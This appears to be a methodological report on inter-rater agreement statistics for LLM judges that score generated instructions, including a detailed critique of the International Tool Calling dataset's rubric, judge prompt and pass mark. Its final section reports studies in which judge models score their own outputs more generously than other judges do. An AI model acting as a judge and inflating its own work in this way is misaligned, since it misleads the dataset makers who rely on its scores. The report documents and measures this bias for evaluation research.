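# Scoring machine-generated instructions with five-point rubrics, and how reliable the scores are

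## What is being scored, and how agreement between raters is measured

Large language models learn from examples how to follow instructions. Most examples pair a request that a user might type with a suitable response. Developers need very large numbers of them, first to train a model and then to test it. People write them slowly and must be paid, so dataset makers now use other models to do much of the writing. They give a model a few sample requests, a document, or the description of a software tool, and ask it to write many new requests based on that material.

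In this report, an *instruction* is any request to a language model, including generated user queries and the question half of question-answer pairs. Many machine-generated instructions are useless. Some repeat others, some are too vague for anyone to tell a good response from a bad one, and some sound fine but can't be carried out, like a query that asks a currency converter for next year's exchange rate. Because instructions are easy to generate, dataset makers tend to produce far more than they need and discard the worst. One common way to choose is to score every instruction from 1 to 5 on a few named qualities and keep those that score well. The International Tool Calling dataset, a collection of user queries for models that operate external software, was filtered this way.

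The scores determine which instructions a model is trained or tested on, so it matters whether they are meaningful. Most of the evidence on this consists of agreement statistics, which are easy to misread.

### Rubrics and judges

A rubric is a written scoring guide. The idea comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to mark essays. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) apply it to language models, defining a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for judging output. They classify rubrics by how finely each one divides quality. With a holistic rubric, raters give one overall verdict. With an analytic rubric, they score each dimension of quality, such as clarity or specificity, separately. An atomic rubric divides quality further, into yes-or-no statements. The five-point rubrics that dataset makers use are nearly always analytic.

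An anchor is the description attached to a point on the scale. A clarity scale might anchor 1 as "vague or confusing", 3 as "understandable with some guesswork" and 5 as "open to only one reasonable reading". If 2 and 4 have no anchors, each rater has to decide independently what those scores mean.

Five-point scores are ordinal, meaning that a 5 is better than a 4, but the step from 4 to 5 may not be the same size as the step from 1 to 2. People average such scores anyway, and several of the statistics below assume equal steps.

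An LLM judge is a large language model that receives the rubric and the item in its prompt and returns the scores. The dataset maker then sets a pass mark, say 4, and keeps everything at or above it. At that mark, a disagreement between 3 and 4 affects whether an instruction is kept, while a disagreement between 4 and 5 does not. None of the standard agreement statistics reflects this difference unless someone first converts the scores to pass and fail.

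### Agreement, self-consistency and validity

Agreement between raters is separate from self-consistency, which is whether one rater would give the same item the same score again. People's scoring drifts as they get tired, and a language model usually generates text with some randomness, so the same prompt can yield a 4 on one run and a 3 on the next. Changing the prompt's layout can also change the score. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which leading judges had inconsistent preferences in roughly a quarter of difficult comparisons. The formulas for agreement between raters also work for one rater on two occasions, with the second run taking the place of the second rater. A judge with poor self-consistency can't agree well with anyone else, so it makes sense to check self-consistency first.

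The last and hardest question is validity, or whether the clarity score measures clarity. If a rubric told raters to score clarity by counting words, they would agree almost perfectly, but their scores would not measure clarity. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a 2008 survey that the field still relies on, Artstein and Poesio illustrate this with two witnesses to the same event, who may share a prejudice and both be wrong. They treat agreement as a precondition for validity, since raters who contradict each other can't all be right. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, adds that low agreement doesn't always mean bad data, because some items are open to more than one reading.

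Shared prejudice is a real concern with LLM judges, because two models trained on similar text may both mistake long, fluent instructions for clear ones. Caban (2026) makes a related argument in *Measurement Without Validity*, that raters can agree on every score and still measure the wrong thing if the generated test tasks are off target. Analytic rubrics also suffer from halo, where a rater's general impression of an item influences scores that are meant to be separate. If two raters have the same general impression, their agreement figures will then look good on every dimension.

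### Raw agreement and kappa

Suppose two raters score the same $N$ instructions. Raw agreement is the share that receive identical scores:

$$P_o = \frac{\text{items with identical scores}}{N}$$

A raw agreement of 0.70 means that the raters gave the same score to 70 of every 100 items. This measure is the easiest to understand, but it doesn't compare well across studies. One of the two reasons Artstein and Poesio give is that raters match by chance more often when there are fewer categories. Raters who choose at random between two labels will match half the time, and with three labels a third of the time. By the same arithmetic, they will match a fifth of the time on a five-point scale. So a dataset maker who converts five-point scores to pass or fail before comparing raters will usually see agreement rise, even though the raters' judgments are no better.

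The other reason is uneven use of the categories. If two raters each put 95% of items in one category and 5% in the other without looking at them, they will match on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2$, or 90.5%, of the items.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_{c} p_{1c}\,p_{2c}$$

Here $p_{1c}$ is the share of items to which the first rater gives score $c$, and $p_{2c}$ is the same share for the second rater. $P_e$ is therefore the agreement expected if each rater used each score as often as they actually did but assigned the scores to items at random. The numerator is the raters' agreement beyond that level, and the denominator is the most they could have reached beyond it. A kappa of 0.5 means they achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative when raters agree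 less often than chance would predict.

Cohen's version needs the same two raters on every item. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to a panel. With $m$ raters per item, and $n_{ic}$ of them giving item $i$ the score $c$:

$$P_i = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{c} n_{ic}(n_{ic}-1), \qquad \kappa_F = \frac{\bar P - P_e}{1-P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_c \bar p_c^{\,2}$$

$P_i$ is the share of rater pairs that match on item $i$, $\bar P$ is its average over all items, and $\bar p_c$ is the share of all raters' scores that equal $c$. If four judges out of five give an item a 4 and the fifth gives it a 5, then 12 of the 20 ordered pairs match and $P_i$ is 0.6. If the fifth judge gives it a 1 instead, $P_i$ is still 0.6. Both kappas count only exact matches and ignore how far apart the other scores are.

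Fleiss' kappa allows the raters to change from item to item, as long as each item has the same number of raters. Caban argues that this makes it the right choice for rotating judges who give yes-or-no or other unordered verdicts. He objects to the common use of Cohen's kappa in such cases, because its chance term assumes a fixed pair of raters. He surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic. He picked the papers by hand to cover known kinds of failure, so the proportion may not hold for the wider literature.

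### What happens when nearly everything passes

Kappa is known to be low in some cases where raters usually agree, and this can happen when most items are good. For example, two raters might give pass-or-fail verdicts on 100 instructions and agree on 90 of them, with five of the other instructions passed only by the first rater and five only by the second.

| Case | Both pass | Both fail | Disagree | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
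|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Lopsided | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

Raw agreement is 0.9 in both cases. In the balanced case, each rater passes 50 items and fails 50, so chance agreement is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$ and kappa is $(0.9-0.5)/(1-0.5) = 0.80$. In the lopsided case, each rater passes 95 and fails 5, so chance agreement rises to 0.905 and kappa falls to $(0.9-0.905)/(1-0.905)$, about −0.05. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) uses the lopsided counts as one of fourteen test cases for rival statistics.

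The same thing happens with real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and judged whether each dog was fit for breeding. The vets agreed on 53 dogs, 52 of which they judged fit, and kappa was 0.18. The researchers then hypothetically changed the split of agreed cases to 27 fit and 26 unfit, leaving the seven disagreements unchanged, and kappa rose to 0.77.

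*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) treats the low kappa largely as a distortion and reports raw agreement next to it, so that readers can tell inconsistent judging from an effect of lopsided labels. Statisticians have also developed replacements for kappa. The best known is Gwet's AC1, which has the same form but a different chance term. For two categories that term is $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average share of passes. In the lopsided case the term is 0.095 and AC1 is 0.89. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) shows a similar gap in rubric data. Human annotators answered yes to one criterion in only 11.8% of cases, and for that criterion kappa was 0.411 while AC1 was 0.846.

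But look again at the lopsided table. Each rater failed five instructions, and they didn't fail a single one in common. If the purpose of scoring is to catch bad instructions, these two raters have given no evidence that they can do it, and a kappa of about zero reports that fairly. An AC1 of 0.89 would be false comfort. Kowalska and colleagues recommend working out agreement separately for each verdict. With $a$ joint passes, $d$ joint fails and $b + c$ disagreements:

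$$P_{\text{pass}} = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c}, \qquad P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{2d}{2d+b+c}$$

The vets' agreement was 94% on yes and 22% on no. For the balanced raters above, agreement is 90% on both passes and fails, while for the lopsided pair it is about 95% on passes and 0% on fails. For a filter, separate figures for passes and fails are probably more useful than any single coefficient.

The problem is worse when people check only the items that have already passed. Most of the bad items are gone, so the remaining scores cluster near the top, and kappa may be low however careful the checkers are.

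### Counting the size of a disagreement

Unweighted kappa treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 on a five-point scale the same as one between 1 and 5, though the second is far more serious. For this reason, *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends weighted kappa or alpha for ordered ratings, and Caban calls using unweighted Cohen's kappa on such a scale an error.

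Quadratically weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with the square of the distance:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(K-1)^2}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of items that the first rater scores $i$ and the second scores $j$, $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and $K$ is the number of points on the scale. On a five-point scale with quadratic weights, the penalty is 1/16 for 4 against 5 and 1 for 1 against 5. With linear weights, the penalties are 1/4 and 1. The result is the fraction of the penalty expected by chance that the raters avoided. A few extreme disagreements can lower the quadratic version a lot, while frequent one-point disagreements barely affect it. This is a problem if the one-point disagreements are all between 3 and 4 and the pass mark is 4.

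Krippendorff's alpha also works from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average observed disagreement between scores for the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between scores drawn from the whole pool regardless of item. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing scores, so it is useful when different people rate different batches. Computing it requires choosing a difference function. The nominal function counts every mismatch as 1, while the interval function squares the numerical gap, as quadratic kappa does.

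Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example with four observers, twelve items and values from 1 to 5, some of them missing. The same scores give an alpha of 0.743 with the nominal difference function, 0.815 with the ordinal one and 0.849 with the interval one. Alpha rises because most of the disagreements were small. An alpha for a five-point rubric is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the function used.

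The ordinal function, which Caban recommends for panels of judges using a 1-to-5 rubric, needs a closer look. It measures the gap between two scores by how many ratings lie between them:

$$\delta_{ck} = \sum_{g=c}^{k} n_g - \frac{n_c+n_k}{2}$$

where $n_g$ is the number of times raters used score $g$, and the penalty is $\delta_{ck}^2$. Suppose a pool of 100 scores contains two 1s, three 2s, five 3s, forty 4s and fifty 5s, which is a believable spread for generated instructions. The gap between 4 and 5 is then 45, and the gap between 1 and 5 is 74. Squared, the smaller disagreement costs 37% of the larger, against 6% under quadratic kappa. The gap between 1 and 3 is only 6.5, so on these data ordinal alpha punishes a 4 against a 5 far more than a 1 against a 3. There's a logic to it: where almost everything is a 4 or a 5, that distinction carries most of the information about rank. Someone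 who only wants to weed out the 1s and 2s may not want it.

Alpha pools both raters' scores to calculate the agreement expected by chance, while Cohen's kappa keeps them separate, so James is wrong to state that the two are mathematically the same for two raters and unordered categories. On large samples, alpha instead approaches Scott's pi, an older coefficient that also pools the scores. Fleiss' kappa, despite its name, also generalises Scott's pi. The difference between alpha and Cohen's kappa is small when the raters use the scale alike and grows when one of them is more generous.

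### Correlation and absolute agreement

Many studies of LLM judges report a Pearson correlation with human scores:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two raters' scores for item $i$ and the barred letters are their averages. It runs from −1 to 1, and it tells how closely the pairs of scores fall along some straight line. Any upward-sloping line will do. A judge could add a point to every human score, or squeeze them all into the range from 3 to 5, and the correlation would stay at 1.

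The intraclass correlation, or ICC, for absolute agreement closes that loophole. Li and colleagues use this version for a single rater:

$$\text{ICC}(A,1) = \frac{M_{\text{items}} - M_{\text{rest}}}{M_{\text{items}} + \frac{k}{n}\,(M_{\text{raters}} - M_{\text{rest}}) + (k-1)\,M_{\text{rest}}}$$

for $n$ items and $k$ raters. $M_{\text{items}}$ measures how far the items' average scores spread out, $M_{\text{raters}}$ how far the raters' averages differ from one another, and $M_{\text{rest}}$ whatever variation is left over. Roughly, the ICC is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items. Differences in the raters' general level count against it, and so does noise. Some papers call the same quantity ICC(2,1).

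Suppose people score four instructions 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an LLM judge scores the same four 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge has the order exactly right and is one point too generous every time. The items' averages are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, which gives $M_{\text{items}} = 10/3$. The raters' averages are 2.5 and 3.5, so $M_{\text{raters}} = 2$. Nothing is left over, so $M_{\text{rest}} = 0$, and

$$\text{ICC}(A,1) = \frac{10/3}{10/3 + \frac{2}{4}\times 2} = \frac{3.33}{4.33} \approx 0.77$$

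The other statistics on the same eight scores:

| Statistic | Is 4 against 5 a smaller error than 1 against 5? | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Raw (exact) agreement | No | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | No | −0.23 |
| Fleiss' kappa | No | −0.28 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | Yes | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, nominal | No | −0.12 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | Yes, by an amount that depends on how often raters use each score | 0.73 |
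| Pearson correlation | Yes, but it measures distance from a line and not from equality | 1 |
| ICC, absolute agreement, single rater | Yes | 0.77 |

A paper could truthfully report any one of these figures. From the correlation alone, readers would think the judge could replace the human raters, but they would think it was worse than guessing if they saw only Cohen's kappa.

Which one matters depends on how the scores will be used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, a psychology paper, explains that a rater's general level hardly matters if researchers rank items and take the top group, but does matter if they select everything above a fixed score. With a fixed pass mark of 4, the people in the example keep one instruction and the judge keeps two, although their scores are perfectly correlated. Keeping the judge's top quarter would have avoided the problem.

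Severity is psychologists' term for a steady tendency to score low, and leniency is their term for the opposite. A quick test for either is to compute a second ICC, for consistency, which leaves out differences in the raters' general level. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, advise comparing this figure with the one for absolute agreement, because a clearly higher consistency figure means there is systematic bias between raters. Here consistency is 1 and absolute agreement is 0.77. The difference comes from the judge's extra point, which a dataset maker who knows about it can subtract. Adjusting a judge so that its 4 means what a human 4 means is called calibration, and the fixed sample of human-scored items used for this is called an anchor set.

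The ICC has a weakness much like kappa's, because it depends on how varied the items are. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, a review protocol from July 2026, separates agreement (whether the scores are identical) from reliability (whether the scores distinguish the items), and the ICC reflects reliability more than agreement. If people score the four instructions 3, 3, 4 and 4, and the judge again adds a point to each, the error is the same as before, but the ICC falls from 0.77 to 0.40 because the items now differ less. The average absolute difference stays at 1. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* suggests reporting it alongside the ICC for continuous scores, which seems right for five-point scores too.

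Studies also differ in whether they report the reliability of one rater or of an average over several. The average is more reliable because individual raters' quirks partly cancel. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, one annotator's grade on a 0-to-4 scale had an alpha of 0.571, while the average grade of a panel had an ICC of 0.802. Alpha and ICC are different statistics, so the figures are only loosely comparable, but much of the gap comes from averaging. The panel figure is little guide to the reliability of a dataset in which one person, or one run of one judge, scored each item.

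### Labels and thresholds

Nobody can say from first principles how high a kappa should be, so most papers use the labels that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977: below 0 is poor, 0 to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and 0.81 to 1 almost perfect. Landis and Koch offered no evidence for these boundaries, and other authors have drawn them elsewhere. The vets' 0.18 is "slight" on their scale and "poor" on two others that Kowalska and colleagues consulted. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats anything above 0.6 as generally acceptable. Caban calls it a category error to apply the Landis-Koch labels to LLM judges, because the scale came from behavioural research with human raters.

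The vets' figure also had a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.38, so the data from 60 dogs were consistent with both no agreement beyond chance and "fair" agreement. Validation samples for generated instructions are often not much bigger, and a label reported without an interval doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is.

Krippendorff's thresholds for alpha are stricter. He recommends relying on data at 0.80 or above, drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and discarding anything lower. These thresholds are also conventions. In Krippendorff's example, alpha is 0.743 if the five values are treated as unordered categories and 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, so the choice determines whether the data meet the 0.80 threshold. Caban proposes 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 where a score decides whether a system goes into use. Tying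 the threshold to how serious a mistake would be is sensible, though the particular numbers are still a matter of judgement.

In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta traced the 0.8 threshold to a remark Krippendorff made in 1980 about content analysis, the systematic coding of texts by hand. He had noted that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended not to reach significance when reliability was below 0.8. Training a model on hand-coded data is a different use, so they tested the threshold by simulation. They created 3,000 artificial items, each with a known correct label out of five possible ones, then corrupted the labels to imitate human error at every level of kappa from 0 to 1. They trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted items and tested it on the other 1,000, once against the corrupted labels and once against the true ones.

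When the errors were random, the network tolerated them even at low kappa because they had no pattern to learn. It scored better against the true labels than against the corrupted ones. When the simulated raters overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its accuracy against the corrupted labels was higher than its real accuracy. Where the features only weakly predicted the labels, this inflation could appear even with kappa above 0.8. An LLM judge that gives a 4 to anything it can't classify makes the same kind of error. Reidsma and Carletta advised looking for patterns in the items on which raters disagree, for instance by checking whether one rater's score on those items predicts the other's.

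## The scoring rubric of the International Tool Calling dataset

In *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset*, Zhang and Zhu (2026) published both the rubric for their dataset (ITC) and the prompt they gave the judges. The two differ in ways that could have affected which queries were kept.

Answering an ITC query requires calling one or more web APIs (application programming interfaces), which are services that a program can call over the internet with a structured request, for instance to look up an exchange rate. Zhang and Zhu collected 49,937 APIs, tested each weekly with automated scripts, and kept the 3,571 that worked reliably.

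### Generating the queries

They generated the queries with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is now well behind the best. They gave it the description of one API or a small set of APIs, along with one to three sample queries from a hand-picked pool of 36. Most of the new queries need a single call to one API. The rest need several calls, sometimes in a chain where the output of one call feeds the next. One chained example in the paper is a request for a secure password and its MD5 hash, a fixed-length code computed from the password.

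The prompt for generating single-call queries has ten rules. A query must be one or two sentences long, leave out the API's name, keep to the API's features and parameters, and be in the language of the API's country. It must also give concrete details and avoid generic phrases like "this xxx", "the xxx" or "a xxx". The scoring prompt repeats this rule.

According to the main text, GPT-4o wrote three queries for each API or set of APIs, but the printed prompts all specify ten. Ten fits the total of 44,198 queries better. Ten queries for each of the 3,571 APIs would make 35,710, leaving 8,488, or 19%, for tasks with several calls, which make up 18.5% of the finished dataset. The number matters because a model that has to write ten queries about one narrow service will probably repeat itself. A rubric applied to one query at a time can't catch repetition, and Zhang and Zhu describe no separate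 step for removing near-duplicates.

### The rubric in the appendix

Two more models from 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, then scored every query from 1 to 5 on five dimensions. Zhang and Zhu kept only the queries that scored highly enough with both models. This removed 25,830 queries (58.4%) and left 18,368. Human annotators later rejected 4.5% of those.

The paper's appendix defines the dimensions and gives anchors for scores of 1, 3 and 5:

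| Dimension | What it measures | Anchor for 1 | Anchor for 3 | Anchor for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Fit between the instruction and the aim of the task | Completely irrelevant | Partially relevant | Highly aligned with the task |
| Practicality | Whether the instruction is feasible and executable in a real setting | Hard to implement | Feasible but with obstacles | Directly applicable |
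| Linguistic applicability | Grammar, and fit with the language and culture | Incorrect or awkward | Basically fluent | Standard, natural, idiomatic |
| Clarity | Whether the instruction is well expressed, coherent and easy to understand | Vague or confusing | Understandable but ambiguous | Clear and unambiguous |
| Specificity | Level of detail and focus | Overly broad or vague | Some details present | Detailed, focused, unambiguous |

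The scores of 2 and 4 have no anchors, which is awkward for 4 because the pass mark is somewhere around it.

The dimensions also overlap. The rubric describes a 1 as "vague" and a 5 as "unambiguous" for both clarity and specificity. The longer definition of linguistic applicability also lists being unambiguous as a mark of a high score, so a query with two possible meanings could lose points on three of the five dimensions for one fault. The definition of clarity includes being actionable, which sounds more like practicality.

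### The prompt for the judges

Still, a human rater could work with this table. The prompt that Zhang and Zhu printed for the judges contains none of it. Instead there is one scale for all five dimensions: 1 means that the query doesn't meet the standard, 2 that it partially meets it, 3 that it meets the basic standard, 4 that it meets the standard well and 5 that it fully meets it. The judges had to work out what "the standard" was from a one-line definition of each dimension. (How much difference anchors make is a matter for a later section.)

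Those definitions don't match the appendix either. In the prompt, relevance is how well the query matches what the API can do. This is arguably an improvement, since "the task" is hard to define when the query is the task. Linguistic applicability becomes "language appropriateness", meaning whether the language suits the target users, with no mention of grammar.

The change to practicality is more serious. In the appendix, practicality means that someone could carry out the instruction, but in the prompt it means that the query reflects how people really use such services. A query asking a currency converter for next year's exchange rate could score well under the prompt because many people would like to know it, even though no converter can answer it. A request to convert 1 Icelandic króna into Mongolian tögrög is easy to carry out, but hardly anyone would make it. Executability seems more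 important than realism for a dataset about calling tools, yet the prompt has no dimension for it. The closest is relevance, which covers the API's functions but not whether the query supplies the details a call needs.

Clarity and specificity already overlapped in the appendix, and in the prompt they are almost the same. The prompt defines specificity as whether the query is "specific enough" to use the API's capabilities. It defines clarity as whether the query is "specific enough", avoids ambiguous terms such as "this xxx", "the xxx" or "a xxx", and makes use of the API's features. GPT-4o was also told to avoid these terms when writing the queries, so the clarity score measures to some extent whether it followed that rule. Taken literally, the rule would penalise most English sentences, including the paper's request for "a secure password". Chinese has no articles, so the rule must mean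 something else for the 3,504 Chinese queries in the final dataset.

The judges may also have had too little information. In the appendix, Zhang and Zhu write that the judges scored each query together with "relevant API information", but the printed prompt mentions only the API's name, and its one visible slot is for the query. A judge that saw only a name couldn't know which parameters the API accepts, so it couldn't have scored executability even if the prompt had asked for it.

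Evidence from a different kind of text suggests that a model might not separate clarity from specificity anyway. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) examines how DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini models scored university students' work on three dimensions: coverage and accuracy, justification and reasoning, and terminology and clarity. Correlations between the dimensions ran from 0.82 to 0.99. For DeepSeek's scores, with the other two dimensions held constant, a higher score for terminology and clarity went with a slightly lower grade from the human instructor. Such implausible results are typical of regressions on variables that barely differ. The paper concludes that the three scores largely capture one underlying quality, even though the dimensions had more distinct definitions than clarity and specificity have in the ITC prompt. The ITC judges also gave all five scores in a single response, which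 makes halo more likely because the model generates each score with the earlier ones in its context.

### Where the pass mark lies

The prompt instructs the judge to average its five whole-number scores, round the average to the nearest whole number, and pass the query if the result is 4 or more. A query therefore passes if its scores sum to at least 18, an average of 3.6. But in the main text, Zhang and Zhu write that they kept only queries "scoring above 4 from both models". If they meant the average before rounding, the five scores must sum to at least 21. If they meant the rounded average, it must be 5, which requires a sum of at least 23.

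There are $5^5 = 3{,}125$ ways to give a query five scores from 1 to 5, so it's possible to count how many would pass:

| Rule | Lowest passing sum | Lowest passing average | Score patterns that pass | Lowest score possible on any one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded average of 4 or more | 18 | 3.6 | 687 | 1 |
| Unrounded average above 4 | 21 | 4.2 | 126 | 1 |
| Rounded average above 4 | 23 | 4.6 | 21 | 3 |

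These filters are very different, and Zhang and Zhu don't explain the discrepancy. The prompt is also inconsistent. One step instructs the judge to mark a query as needing improvement if its total is below 3, but the closing line sets that limit at 4, so the judge has conflicting instructions for a query with a total of 3. This could matter if Zhang and Zhu relied on the judge's written verdict, but not if they applied the pass mark to the scores themselves.

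The high removal rate is some reason to think ITC used one of the stricter rules. Language models tend to be generous when they score several dimensions out of 5. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models scored each other's answers to medical questions on five dimensions from 0 to 5, and six of the eight models' answers averaged more than 20 points out of 25. A required sum of 18 would probably have let most such answers through, whereas ITC lost more than half of its queries. But GPT-4o's queries may have been worse. Zhang and Zhu report that many had unclear requirements or little relevance.

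A single overall score avoids the problem because there is nothing to average or round. In *FineInstructions* (2026), a small judge model scores each generated pair of instruction and answer from 1 to 5, and pairs with 4 or more stay in the dataset. The judge still has to weigh the pair's faults against its merits, though, and nobody can see how it does so.

Requiring both ITC judges to pass a query makes the filter stricter, but it doesn't show how well they agreed. 41.6% of the queries passed both judges, and Zhang and Zhu don't report how many each judge passed. Claude and Gemini might have passed exactly the same queries, or each might have passed about 64% independently of the other, in which case they would have agreed on only 54% and kappa would be zero. A later section covers whether two judges make the same mistakes.

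### Averages and minimums

Suppose someone asks a weather API to "check the weather for my trip". The request is relevant, realistic and idiomatic, so a judge might give it a 5 on each of those criteria. But it names no place or date, so nobody could turn it into a working call without guessing, and the judge might give it a 2 for clarity and a 1 for specificity. The scores add up to 18 and average 3.6, so the query still passes under the prompt's rule.

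An average lets a high score on one dimension make up for a low score on another. That's reasonable for qualities that trade off, like elegance and brevity, but not for requirements that a query has to meet. Of the 687 score patterns that pass with a sum of 18 or more, 465 include at least one score of 1 or 2. Real scores aren't spread evenly over the patterns, and the halo effect makes lopsided ones rarer, so the share of bad queries that pass this way is surely much smaller. Even if the required sum is raised to 21, a query with four 5s and a 1 still passes. With a required sum of 23, no query with a score below 3 can pass.

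Overlapping dimensions make the average harder to interpret. If clarity and specificity are really one quality, that quality accounts for two fifths of the total. A query that scores 5 on the other three dimensions and 2 on both of these averages 3.8, so it fails a rule that requires more than 4. If the two dimensions were merged, its scores would be 5, 5, 5 and 2, and it would pass with an average of 4.25. Choosing how many dimensions to list therefore also sets the weights, perhaps unintentionally.

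A simple remedy is to set a minimum for each dimension as well as for the average. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a judge to score model-written reflections on documents from 1 to 5 for relevance, specificity, tone and grounding in a written set of principles. The judge accepts a reflection only if the average is at least 4 and no dimension scores 2 or below. The weather query would fail both tests, and a query with four 5s and a 1 would fail the second despite its average of 4.2. The rubric also caps the score for certain faults. For example, a formulaic opening limits the affected dimension to 3. Human reviewers give an accept or reject verdict as well as scores, so it is possible to check whether the rule rejects what people would reject. A similar check for ITC might have shown whether 18, 21 or 23 was the right sum.

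Li, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis*, also combine an average with minimums. They generate factual questions with answers and first apply three yes-or-no checks, such as whether the answer is correct. Questions that pass are scored on five dimensions, for up to 12 points in total. A zero on any dimension excludes the question, and the average over two judges must be at least 8. It makes sense to check correctness separately, because a wrong answer makes even a well-written question useless.

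Setting a minimum for every score can reject good queries. With five dimensions and two judges, each query gets ten scores, and a single score below the minimum is enough to reject it. If each score for a good query had a 3% chance of falling below the minimum by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, then $1 - 0.97^{10}$, or 26%, of good queries would be lost. That's usually acceptable when a model can write thousands more at little expense. It's less acceptable if the mistakes fall mainly on certain queries, such as those in languages that the judge handles poorly. ITC covers 29 languages, some with fewer than ten queries.

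Overlap between criteria is less of a problem when a rubric takes the minimum of the scores than when it averages them. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) analyses 210 attempts at consulting tasks, scored on five criteria. The criteria for data integrity and correct execution correlated at 0.74, and the five together probably measured only two or three separate qualities. Adding the scores therefore overstates how much the rubric measures. But three of the criteria mattered individually, mainly because a low score on any one of them could prevent an attempt from being accepted. Two criteria can be nearly redundant over a whole dataset and still differ on the few items where the difference decides the outcome.

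Zhang and Zhu didn't train a model on the unfiltered queries for comparison, so it's unclear whether any of this filtering produces better training data. Li and colleagues did make such a comparison with their factual questions. Leaving out the quality filter lowered a model's average accuracy on six knowledge tests from 22.8% to 21.7%. Accuracy depended much more on how evenly the questions covered their subject matter.

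### Why the judges came from other companies

GPT-4o wrote all of ITC's queries, and models from two other companies scored them. Zhang and Zhu call these judges "independent" but explain their reasoning only for the next stage, in which GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini each wrote answers to the queries and other models evaluated them. They wanted to separate the source of a text from its evaluation at that stage, and the same reasoning presumably applied to the queries. By contrast, DeepSeek V3.2 wrote the factual questions for the 12-point rubric described above and was also one of its two judges.

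The worry is self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own text over equally good text by others. It's hard to measure, because a judge that gives its own text high scores may be right. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, dealt with this by collecting human scores for 5,364 responses from nine models, mostly on five-point scales, and fitting a regression:

$$\tilde S = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own text}] + \lambda_j\,[\text{same family}] + \eta_d + \varepsilon$$

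Judge $j$'s score is $\tilde S$, and $S$ is the average human score for the same response. The term $\delta_j$ is the judge's general leniency, $\beta_j$ is how closely its scores follow the human scores, $\eta_d$ is any shift specific to the dimension, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. The brackets equal 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The bonus a judge gives its own text is $\gamma_j$, and the bonus it gives other models from the same company is $\lambda_j$.

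GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both gave their own responses a bonus, and GPT and Claude judges also favoured their own families. The bonuses were small, around 0.02 on scores scaled to a maximum of 1, or roughly a tenth of a point out of 5. The human scores used as a reference were not very reliable, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.28, but the main results held when scores from other models replaced them. This is direct evidence that GPT-4o would have scored its own writing slightly generously, at least for responses, since the study did not cover instructions.

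Ansari and colleagues found larger effects in newer models, with a set-up close to ITC's. Each judge scored eight unlabelled answers to each of 620 medical questions on five dimensions, and also ranked them from best to worst. To cancel out the quality of an answer, the researchers compared how its own model judged it with how the seven other models judged the same answer:

| Judge | Places by which it ranked its own answers higher than the others did | Difference in average score (0 to 5) |
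|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
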